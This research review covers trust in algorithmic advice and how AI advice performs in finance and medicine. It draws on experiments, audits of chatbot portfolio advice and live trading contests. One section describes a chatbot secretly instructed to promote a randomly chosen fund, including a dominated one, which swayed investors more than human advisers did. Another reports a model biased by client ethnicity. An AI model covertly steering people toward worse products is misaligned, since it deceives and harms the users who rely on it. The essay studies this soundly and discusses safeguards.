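In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All of them then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, and guessed again. Some were told that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. The average weight on the advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label. At those averages, someone who first guessed 140 pounds would have moved to about 147 and 150 pounds, respectively.

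People also favored advice labeled as coming from an algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

The preference was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when the alternative was another person's estimate. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

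These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen any forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from anyone, so a person who prefers their own guess to an algorithm's may be overconfident without disliking algorithms. Even when told that the advice came from an algorithm, participants in Logg and colleagues' study moved less than halfway toward it, although it was the average of 415 people's guesses and so deserved much more weight than one person's guess.

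An investor who makes their own decisions is choosing between an AI adviser and themselves, and Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for algorithms in that kind of choice. Someone choosing a first adviser is comparing two outside sources, which should favor the AI. The experiments don't cover clients with a long-standing human adviser, because the human was always a stranger.

### Matters of taste and matters of health

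People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. According to the literature review in Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less as tasks became more subjective, and thought algorithms lacked the human abilities such tasks require. In this literature, buying stocks counts as an objective task and recommending jokes as a subjective one. Logg and colleagues' attraction experiment is an exception to this pattern, because judging attraction is highly subjective.

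Investing involves both kinds of task. Comparing two funds' fees takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether to retire early or help a child buy a house depends on what the client values. If the pattern holds, people would accept an AI's choice of funds before its advice about their lives, and a hybrid service would suit them well. But the pattern came from people's beliefs about what computers cannot do, and those beliefs date from before chatbots could discuss such decisions.

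Early experiments also found resistance to computer advice in medicine, where there is a clear standard of accuracy. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, in which people who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer. People may also think less of doctors who use computers, since a 2013 study that Dietvorst and colleagues cite found that people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person.

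Logg and colleagues doubt that the operation study shows a bias against computers. Participants did not know how accurate the doctor or the computer was, and a patient in 2006 had good reason to think that a doctor knew more. The study also compared the computer with an expert, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly compared computers with ordinary people. Turel and Kalhan, whose work Antoniou reviews, measured unconscious attitudes and found that the bias against AI was stronger when the alternative was a human expert than when it was someone like the participant.

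Dietvorst and colleagues note that patients often never learn that an algorithm contributed to their diagnosis, so they do not see its errors. In that case, uptake depends mostly on doctors. Experts may be harder to convince. Besides the national security professionals, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and performed worse. Financial advisers who choose whether to use AI for their clients could behave the same way.

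### Doubting the machine or disliking it

A person may avoid an algorithm because they think it is less able than a human, or because they dislike dealing with a machine however able it is. Better evidence should fix the first problem but not the second. Antoniou separates the two with a model in which someone judges a piece of work after learning who produced it and seeing some evidence of its quality. In simplified form,

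aversion = *w* × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + dislike of algorithms

where dislike of algorithms is measured relative to dislike of humans. The weight *w* is close to 1 when the evidence of quality is poor, so the person has to rely on beliefs about humans and algorithms in general. It falls toward 0 as the evidence gets clearer. Suppose someone believes that humans are 10 points better and dislikes using an algorithm by an amount worth 2 points. With poor evidence and *w* at 0.8, total aversion is 10 points. With good evidence and *w* at 0.2, it is 4 points, and it never falls below 2.

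Antoniou tested the model online in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each participant judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each correct judgment. Some participants were told that economists had written the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some were told nothing about the source. Whatever they were told, the answers were the same. Half of the participants got questions with clear mathematical answers, and the other half got policy questions that required more judgment, where beliefs about the source should matter more.

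The label made no detectable difference for either type of question. Only about 36% of participants had rated their trust in algorithms above 50%, so many people who said they had little trust still judged the chatbots' answers much as they judged the economists'. People's general statements about AI may be a poor predictor of how they treat a particular answer.

The experiment does not prove that the two kinds of aversion are absent, because they could cancel out if people thought chatbots more able but disliked them. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou could rule out only a difference larger than 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5, so a modest effect remains possible. The study had no equivalent test for the policy questions. Participants could also read and judge each answer, while people who delegate their savings have to trust decisions they may never examine.

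The wider literature has moved in the same direction. In Antoniou's review, early studies mostly reported aversion to algorithms, while later ones reported mixed results, no effect or a preference for them. Reviews by Jussupow and colleagues in 2020 and Mahmud and colleagues in 2022 attribute much of the variation to the task, the algorithm's performance and the expertise of the human alternative. Studies repeatedly identify low trust as a cause of aversion, which suggests that doubts about an algorithm's ability matter more than a fixed dislike of machines.

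Dietvorst and Bharti offered a further explanation in 2020, arguing that the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than the difference between two bad ones. Suppose disappointment equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 9 causes a disappointment of 3. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 25 the other half has a larger average error, 12.5, but causes an average disappointment of only 2.5. People would then prefer the less accurate human for the chance of being exactly right.

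This could help explain why investors like active funds, which, unlike index funds, offer some chance of a spectacular result. But it does not explain the 2015 studies, in which participants thought the algorithm was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, yet many still chose the human.

### Financial choices and the power of defaults

Experiments with financial decisions show little general aversion to algorithms. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, summarize several of them, including one by Holzmeister and colleagues in which investors were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human. Germann and Merkle found no strong preference either way, and according to Antoniou, their participants cared mainly about returns. Gaudeul and Giannetti found that traders' use of an algorithm depended mainly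 on how their results without its advice compared with their results with it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, whom Antoniou cites, found that people relied on an algorithm more once they had information about its performance, but still less than they should have.

Lambrecht and colleagues asked whether offering a robo-adviser would bring people into the market. They invited 1,000 people in Britain to join a ten-week investment experiment. One group would invest without help. A second would receive recommendations from an algorithm that matched each person's tolerance for risk. For a third, the algorithm would invest the money automatically, and participants could overrule it at any time. Each person who joined had the equivalent of £50 to invest.

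Nearly 80% of each group joined, so the offer of a robo-adviser did not affect whether people joined. Participants did not yet know how useful it would be. By the last week, however, about 38% of those without help had all their money in cash, compared with 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose algorithm invested automatically.

Compared with having no help, the automatic version left people better off by the equivalent of almost £7.50, about 15% of the initial sum. The algorithm was bound to do well because the researchers designed both the market and the ideal portfolio, so a commercial robo-adviser would probably add less. The gap between the two groups with an algorithm is more informative, because both had access to the same recommendations, were equally free to reject them, and differed only in what happened if they did nothing.

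## How AI advice performs when it is measured

Lambrecht and colleagues could be sure that their algorithm gave good advice, but an AI adviser outside an experiment has to build a track record. Investors need far longer to recognize skill at picking stocks than to notice a lower fee, which is visible at once.

### How long it takes to prove an edge

Tracking error measures how widely a portfolio's yearly alpha varies around its average. Averaging over *N* years divides that noise by the square root of *N*, so the usual test of whether the alpha is more than luck is

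*t* = alpha ÷ (tracking error ÷ √*N*)

Rearranging gives the number of years needed to reach a given *t*:

*N* = (*t* × tracking error ÷ alpha)²

An AI stock picker with a true edge of 2% a year and a tracking error of 6% would need (2 × 6 ÷ 2)² = 36 years of returns to reach a *t*-statistic of 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With half that edge, it would need four times as long.

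| True edge per year | Years needed if tracking error is 2% | If it is 6% | If it is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 144 | 324 |
| 2% | 4 | 36 | 81 |
| 3% | 2 | 16 | 36 |

These figures are optimistic. After 36 years, the stock picker with the 2% edge has only an even chance of passing the test, because its measured average is as likely to fall below 2% as above it. It would need about 70 years for a four-in-five chance. The formula also assumes a constant edge, but AI companies replace their models every few months and trading edges fade as more money follows them. Checking returns monthly instead of yearly does not help, because a month has a twelfth of a year's edge but more than a quarter of its noise.

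### Medical diagnosis

Each diagnosis by a doctor or an AI system can be marked right or wrong, so a difference in skill shows up much sooner. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study by Microsoft AI, published in *Science* in October 2026. In the study, the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

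On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

With gaps that large, reaching a *t*-statistic of 2 takes only about seven very hard cases for each side, or about fifteen typical ones. The typical cases are the better guide to everyday medicine, because generalists seldom see the rare conditions featured in the journal's case reports. The physicians were not specialists, and neither side examined a real patient.

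### Chatbot advice on saving and investing

Economists can judge advice about how much to save and where to keep the money without waiting decades for returns, by comparing it with life cycle theory. The theory holds that people should save while they earn and draw the savings down in retirement, so that their spending stays fairly steady, and should hold fewer stocks as they age. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used the theory to judge GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

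They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot in their own words and to ask it how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third of them mentioned an amount in dollars. The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they

- picked a request by someone of similar age, income and employment status
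- replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own
- sent it to GPT-5.2 and used a smaller model to turn the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest
- drew random pay changes, job losses and market returns, which set the person's finances for the next year.

In one example, a 22-year-old with no savings earned $29,480 a year. GPT-5.2 recommended building an emergency fund, making any pension contributions that an employer would match, and investing in a total-market index fund or a target-date fund. In the simulation, this person saved $6,633 that year and put all but $1,000 of it into diversified stock funds.

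The simulated lives looked better than the respondents' own finances.

| | Respondents now | Following GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Over 99% |
| Share of savings in stocks, among owners | About 40% | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Have less than $10,000 saved | Over 20% in every age group | Almost nobody after age 30 |

Individual stocks, gold and cryptocurrency made up only a few percent of the simulated savings. GPT-5.2 recommended Vanguard products in 6% of its answers, though almost none of the respondents had mentioned the company. By contrast, the human advisers whom Mullainathan and colleagues tested steered clients from cheap index funds into expensive active ones.

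GPT-5.2 was worst at responding to change. Suppose a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 30%. Stocks now make up 66% of the portfolio, and restoring the original 60% means selling about $7,200 of stock. Under life cycle theory, the client should make this sale. Real investors undo about half of such a drift, according to earlier research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. Clients who followed GPT-5.2 would have undone none of it, probably because it usually recommended what to do with new savings and left existing ones alone.

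It also relied on rules of thumb, such as saving a round 10% or 20% of income. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending by about half even when they had ample savings. Some of this was due to how the questions were written. When the researchers wrote the request themselves and included full details of the person's finances, spending fell less after a job loss, but the rebalancing did not improve. *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey's summary for MIT Sloan, which also covers the later GPT-5.6, reports the same weaknesses.

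The advice varied with how people asked for it. Simulations based only on women's requests produced 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than those based on men's, a gap of about $60,000. Simulated wealth was also 4.1% lower for people who knew little about finance than for those who knew more, and 5.7% lower for people who had never asked an AI about money than for those who had. The AI advised women and people with little financial knowledge to hold fewer stocks, and it advised people new to asking AI about money to save less.

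To find out how much of the gender gap came from the questions, the researchers added a randomly chosen "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings came from what people wrote, and a third from the added sentence. Some difference could be justified because women live longer on average, but the chatbot did not explain it. The gaps are also small compared with what the many respondents who own no stocks could expect to gain.

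These results describe people who follow all of the chatbot's recommendations every year of their lives. They also come from single requests with answers of at most 200 words, while real users can ask follow-up questions.

### Chatbots and professional advisers

Doing better than people do on their own is a lower standard than doing better than a professional. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a direct comparison by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy. In it, 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

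Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the human advisers did and adjusted them less to clients' circumstances, though some newer models recommended riskier ones. The advisers tended to be biased towards what they would have chosen for themselves.

The researchers estimated what £100,000 would become after twenty years.

| Adviser | Before fees | After a 1% yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
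| Average human adviser | £230,700 | £190,300 |
| Most cautious AI configuration | £189,100 | no fee |

These sums imply returns of about 4.3% a year for the human recommendations and 3.2% for the most cautious AI. The human advisers' lead comes from recommending riskier portfolios, which earn more on average, so it isn't evidence of skill at picking investments. Any fee above 1.03% a year would erase it.

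The least favorable case for AI is the most cautious AI, a configuration of GPT-5.2 that recommended about the same mix of portfolios as the human advisers. By the study's figures, a client who got those portfolios free would end up about £40,000 ahead of one who paid 1% a year for them. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the fee, which also covers other services that human advisers provide.

AI advice also varies between models. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes an audit of GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for each of 1,000 invented clients, and did so five times per client. Risk tolerance and time horizon influenced all three models' choices most, as they should. But some models chose riskier portfolios overall, so identical clients could get different portfolios depending on which company's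 chatbot they used.

All three models also recommended safer portfolios to some clients because of their age or marital status, which can be relevant to how much risk they should take. Only Claude's recommendations varied with gender and type of employment. Gemini recommended slightly safer portfolios to non-White clients than to White clients who were otherwise identical, a difference that investment theory doesn't justify. A fixed questionnaire, such as a robo-adviser's, avoids this problem if it never asks about ethnicity.

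### AI systems that pick investments

Judging a stock picker on live results can take 36 years, so developers usually test trading systems on past data. These tests can be badly misleading for language models, because their training text may describe what happened next. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%. Its guesses were much less accurate for the months after its training data ended.

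*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of companies' investment spending. The part of the forecasts that relied on memorized outcomes vanished after the training cutoff, though some real predictive ability remained. JPMorgan Chase's announcement that eight of its AI agents had beaten a conventional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds raises a similar question, because they did so only in simulations on past data (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations*, 2026).

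Wang built a test to prevent such leaks. It replays the 2020 crash and rebound, the 2022 market decline, and most of 2026, and shows the AI each headline only after the minute it was published. Some runs also hide company names and dates. Six small and mid-size models traded 56 large American stocks in 91 runs.

None of the runs had an alpha distinguishable from luck. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, after adjusting for returns that anyone could have earned by holding the market or certain styles of stock. A single run could prove little because its alpha was uncertain by about 7.2 points a year. With that much noise, an agent with a true edge of 2% a year would need about 52 years to reach a *t* of 2. The average over all the runs is more informative, as is a test in which Wang replaced each stock the agents traded with a random one from the same industry. In that test, the agents' choices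 ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

The agents also sold low, cutting their stock holdings from 69% of their money at the market's peak in February 2020 to 14% at the bottom a month later. Human advisers claim to earn their fees partly by talking clients out of that mistake. However, the agents were good at following rules. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, its share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points in all six comparisons.

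A model trading live cannot rely on memory of the outcome, because nobody has written about it yet. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, gave eight leading AI models $10,000 each in each of four two-week rounds of trading American technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models lost about a third of the money and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results, counting each model's result in each round separately. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in two of them.

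Winning one trading contest is weak evidence that an AI model will win the next. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen won the first Alpha Arena, a cryptocurrency contest, gaining 22% in 17 days on only 43 trades, while GPT-5 lost 63%. A few weeks later, in one round of the stock contest, Qwen traded 1,418 times, nine times as often as the winner.

More recent models have not clearly done better. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in simulated money and let them trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together they gained 0.62%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 1.86%. Only 35 of the 200 agents beat the fund. Seven days is far too short to measure skill, and the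 agents' results were not fully independent, since all 50 that ran on Opus bought shares in the same chipmaker, including those that could not communicate with the others.

The largest trial with customers' own money was in a much riskier market, memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with little purpose beyond speculation. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe 3,505 accounts in which AI agents traded memecoins for 21 days. Only 16.2% ended with a profit, and the typical account lost about half its money. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that moved all its money in and out fifteen times would have lost half to fees alone. In a second group, which mostly traded simulated money, 15% of the agents made a profit over a week, compared with 53% of human retail traders on the same exchange. Barton and colleagues also gave several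 leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no detectable difference in the quality of their decisions.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) found that some AI agents made money in live markets and often did better than buying and holding. But no agent won consistently, and one design's result on Tesla shares ranged from a 39% loss to a 22% gain, depending on the model behind it. Public contests may also miss the best systems. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former hedge fund data scientist quoted by ThinkAdvisor, expects anyone with a profitable AI strategy to keep quiet about it.

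Funds that advertise their use of AI have longer records, though there is less evidence on them here. Doledec reports in a student essay, *AI Funds vs. Human Expertise*, that the oldest of these funds, which opened in 2017, returned less than the S&P 500 and had larger swings. The studies Doledec cites had mixed results. Some found that AI funds slightly outperformed human-run funds, but the difference often disappeared after costs.

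### Predicting what fund managers will do

An AI that cannot beat the market could still threaten fund managers if it can do their work for less. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a fairly simple neural network on the holdings of 1,706 active American stock funds from 1990 to 2023. For each fund, the network learned from five years of records and then predicted whether the manager would buy, sell or hold each stock in each quarter of the next two years.

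The network predicted the manager's action correctly 71% of the time. Always guessing the manager's most common action would have been right 52% of the time, so the network made about 40% fewer errors. Lauren Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that this makes it "very hard to justify active-management fees for that portion" of a manager's decisions.

The trades the network could not predict were more valuable. The least predictable managers beat the most predictable by 0.79 percentage points over the following year. Copying the predictable trades would therefore give investors a cheaper version of the less successful part of active management, and index funds are already cheaper still.

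Reuter (2025), responding to an earlier draft in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, points out that it is easier to predict whether a manager will buy than how much and when. Reuter also doubts that unpredictable trading is a sign of skill. For example, a fund whose clients keep adding and withdrawing money may trade predictably and earn less for reasons largely unrelated to its manager.

### Where AI advice is better, cheaper or unproven

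| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an illness | Generalist physicians | Better, by a wide margin, in simulated cases |
| Basic plans for saving and investing | What people do now | Better for most people, if they follow the advice |
| Choosing a portfolio for a wealthy client | Professional advisers | Similar or more cautious, so the gain is the lower fee |
| Picking stocks and timing the market | An index fund | Unproven, and worse in most tests so far |

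Better models could soon change the result in the third row, since researchers can test a new chatbot on the same clients within days of its release. The last row will take much longer to settle. Even if a model could beat the market by 2% a year, proving it would take decades of returns, and its developer would have replaced it long before then.

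## Experiments in which people receive AI financial advice

Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who follow all of a chatbot's advice, but real clients may follow much less of it, as the German brokerage's customers did. Several research teams have since given people AI-generated advice, paid them according to their choices, and recorded how much of the advice they used.

### How far people move toward an AI's portfolio

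Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. The task resembled a decision they already faced, because all belonged to workplace pension plans whose members choose their own investments and bear the risk. The researchers then showed participants an AI-recommended portfolio next to their own and let them revise their choices.

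The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two portfolio recommendations. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio with 60% in high-risk products, and GPT-4o had used the same table to produce a conservative one with 20%. Each model's answers varied, so the researchers asked each one 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. Participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation but not which model. They earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $22), depending on how their portfolio did in a simulation.

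Participants were randomly assigned to see one of two recommended portfolios, so the experiment directly measures pass-through, which is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that carried over to the two groups' final portfolios. Choi, Kim and colleagues estimate it at 37%, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%.

| | Aggressive minus conservative recommendation | Difference between the groups' final portfolios | Pass-through |
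|---|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | +0.01 | None detectable |

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility, so it measures excess return per unit of risk. Participants who saw the aggressive portfolio took more risk and could expect higher returns, but they did not get detectably more or less excess return per unit of risk.

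This experiment provides little evidence about whether people can recognize a better portfolio, because neither recommendation was clearly better. The recommendations' Sharpe ratios differed by only 0.07, compared with an average of about 0.48 for participants' initial portfolios. The ranking reverses if the products' returns have a modest positive correlation. The experiment does show that people take on a good part of the risk the AI proposes. If two companies' chatbots recommended stock allocations 30 percentage points apart to identical clients, and 37% of that difference passed through, the clients' stock holdings would end up about 11 points apart.

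After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved toward the recommendation, on average about halfway. Including participants who changed nothing, the average weight on advice was 0.41, close to the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues measured when they told people an estimate came from an algorithm.

Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment might detect a modest effect.

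Some participants were too sure of their own choices. 27% said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, and only 3% were right. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as others did, but less of the change was toward the recommendation. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after the task, so some people may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

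The experiment used models from spring 2024, which developers have since replaced. Participants saw one recommendation on a screen, could not ask questions, and had no real pension at stake. Nobody received advice from a human, so the 37% does not measure whether people follow an AI more or less than they would follow a person.

### When the chatbot promotes the worse fund

A chatbot that can answer questions has more ways to influence people, and the company that runs it may not want them to choose well. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how far a chatbot could push people toward a better or a worse product. The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom played investors.

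Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, at 400 units to the pound, and decided once how much of it to put into an index fund every time. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictional index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, and provider B took 6 units and 3%. For an investor who put in *x* units each time, the final value is proportional to

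- (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with provider A
- (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with provider B

With 50 units, these come to 43.7 for A and 42.7 for B, so A is better. With 100 units, they come to 89.2 for A and 91.2 for B, so B is better. The two are equal at about 67 units. The index's gains and losses multiply both sums equally, so the worse provider pays less whatever the market does, which makes its product strictly dominated.

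The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and was given the investor's amount and both sets of fees. When the researchers asked it for the best provider in a test, it chose correctly 99% of the time. But in the experiment, they instructed it to promote one of the two providers, drawn at random, without telling the investors. Investors had to send the chatbot at least one message and could send up to ten.

The researchers told some investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. Other investors chatted with a human adviser who could earn the same £2.50. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, and an additional group reported working as financial advisers.

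| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the dominated one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the dominated one.

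Investors who knew of the bank's interest followed its chatbot as much as those who did not. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result for shopping chatbots, where telling people that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce sales. Schoar and Sun's participants, by contrast, were less swayed by an adviser who mentioned a commission. This may be because Greubel and colleagues' disclosure was vague. Investors who know that the bank gains from one of two choices, but not which one, cannot tell which way to correct the advice.

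The ordinary people influenced investors' choices less than the bank's chatbot did, by 9.9 points when they promoted the better provider and 13.6 points when they promoted the dominated one. The professionals' influence fell between the two. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the small gap between professionals and chatbots in promoting the dominated provider could be due to chance.

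Bad advice misled many investors who would probably have chosen correctly on their own. Among those who put in 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, perhaps because many of them picked the lower management fee, which was the right choice at that size. Only 48% chose correctly when a chatbot promoted the worse provider. Investors who put in less had the most to gain from good advice. Only 28% of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 74% when the neutral chatbot promoted the better provider and 86% when the bank's chatbot did.

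However, an investor who put in 100 units lost only about 6 pence by choosing the wrong provider if the index grew at its average rate, and no investor could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. Few people would bother to check the chatbot's arithmetic for so little money. Someone moving a pension might be more careful, though the fee gaps that real savers overlook also look small in any one year.

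### Why the chatbot was more persuasive

The chatbots and the human advisers exchanged about the same number of messages with investors and gave clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbots discussed fees in 91% of conversations and the humans in 80.5%, but this did not explain the difference in success. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7.

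Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbots' lead over humans from 12.2 points to 2.2, though 6.3 points remained when the researchers also adjusted for features of the language such as tone. A model may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, and the results were similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 did the rating. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of people's respect for anything labeled AI, because investors knew whether they were talking to a machine.

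Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, varied the wording of advice separately from the label naming its source. They asked 285 American adults to judge advice on eight personal finance decisions, on matters such as saving or debt. For each decision, they wrote the same recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. Some participants saw the correct label, some a wrong one and some none.

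Style affected how people judged the message and its safety more than the label did. The "expert" label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. People preferred the planner's style even when they saw no label. The researchers wrote the planner's version themselves, using the same facts and reasoning as the AI's, so a company could presumably have its chatbot write in that style too.

These participants earned a flat $3 and only stated whether they would rely on the advice. Their ratings of trust and reliance were strongly correlated, but each person gave the two ratings moments apart, which tends to inflate such correlations.

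Customers can be satisfied with bad advice. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the dominated one. The researchers suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt an audit, but that the main safeguard should be a rule against recommending a dominated product unless the firm documents a client-specific reason.

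### What a banker adds

A human can also make advice more persuasive without arguing for it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, published in *Management Science*, with customers of one of Germany's largest savings banks. They recruited people visiting two branches in October and November 2021 and analyzed the decisions of 130 of them.

Each customer considered ten real personal loans from an online lending platform, and the researchers already knew how each loan had turned out. For each loan, the customer received €100 and chose whether to invest it. Customers decided once on their own and once after receiving advice. Everyone earned €10 for taking part, and a lottery selected at least a tenth of the participants to be paid based on the outcome of one of their decisions.

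The researchers trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to produce the advice. For 73% of loans outside the training data, it correctly predicted whether the borrower would default. Then 27 of the bank's advisers judged a set of loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and made their final recommendations, which differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. The advisers' final recommendations were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's advice and the advisers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans that customers saw.

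The researchers randomly divided the customers into three groups. One received the AI's advice, one received the advice of a banker who had worked with the AI, and one received the banker's advice without being told about the AI. Customers were 15.5 points more likely to follow the advice when a banker made the final decision on it than when it came from the AI alone. They followed the banker's advice about as often when they did not know that the banker had used AI, so they do not seem to have valued the combination of banker and AI.

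Customers favored the banker's advice over the AI's most when the investment looked risky. For loans that the adviser had rated above moderate risk, they followed the banker's advice 21.3 percentage points more often than the AI's. For safer loans, the gap was 9.4 points and could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher for customers with a banker's advice, with nearly all the gain on riskier loans. But this figure depends heavily on which loans the customers saw. The AI and the banker gave identical advice on only four of the ten loans, and because the researchers adjust for differences in the advice, the comparison rests on those four. The advice was right on all four, so customers who followed it more closely were bound to do better. Had it been wrong, the banker's involvement would have cost them money, which Yang and colleagues warn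 could happen elsewhere.

Differences in how the advisers were described may also explain part of the effect. Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them, but customers who received only the AI's advice read no such assurance. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment online in 2024 and analyzed the answers of 87 people. Both groups received identical advice and more similar descriptions of the adviser, and read that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. People followed the advice 7.1 points more often when a banker was involved, about half the effect in the branches.

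Before learning who their adviser was, the online participants estimated that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and a banker less often. A belief that bankers were more accurate therefore does not explain why they followed the banker. People who had felt unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust, or comfort in relying on the adviser, when a banker was involved. Those with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. With 87 participants, this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Gennaioli and colleagues' theory that a trusted person makes risk easier to bear.

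Greubel and colleagues found that chatbots influenced people more than human advisers did, but differences between the two studies could explain why their results seem to conflict. Greubel's human advisers were strangers who typed their own arguments and stood to earn a commission. The bankers in the German study never spoke to customers about the loans and only put the bank's name and a person's judgment behind a written recommendation. The AI in that study didn't present arguments to customers either. A service could combine the two advantages by having a chatbot explain the advice and a human approve it, but it would be as effective at selling bad products as good ones.

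### Following the AI but choosing the human

People may follow AI advice even if they would not have chosen an AI adviser. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 participants, who earned money according to their decisions. They received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. In all three, participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

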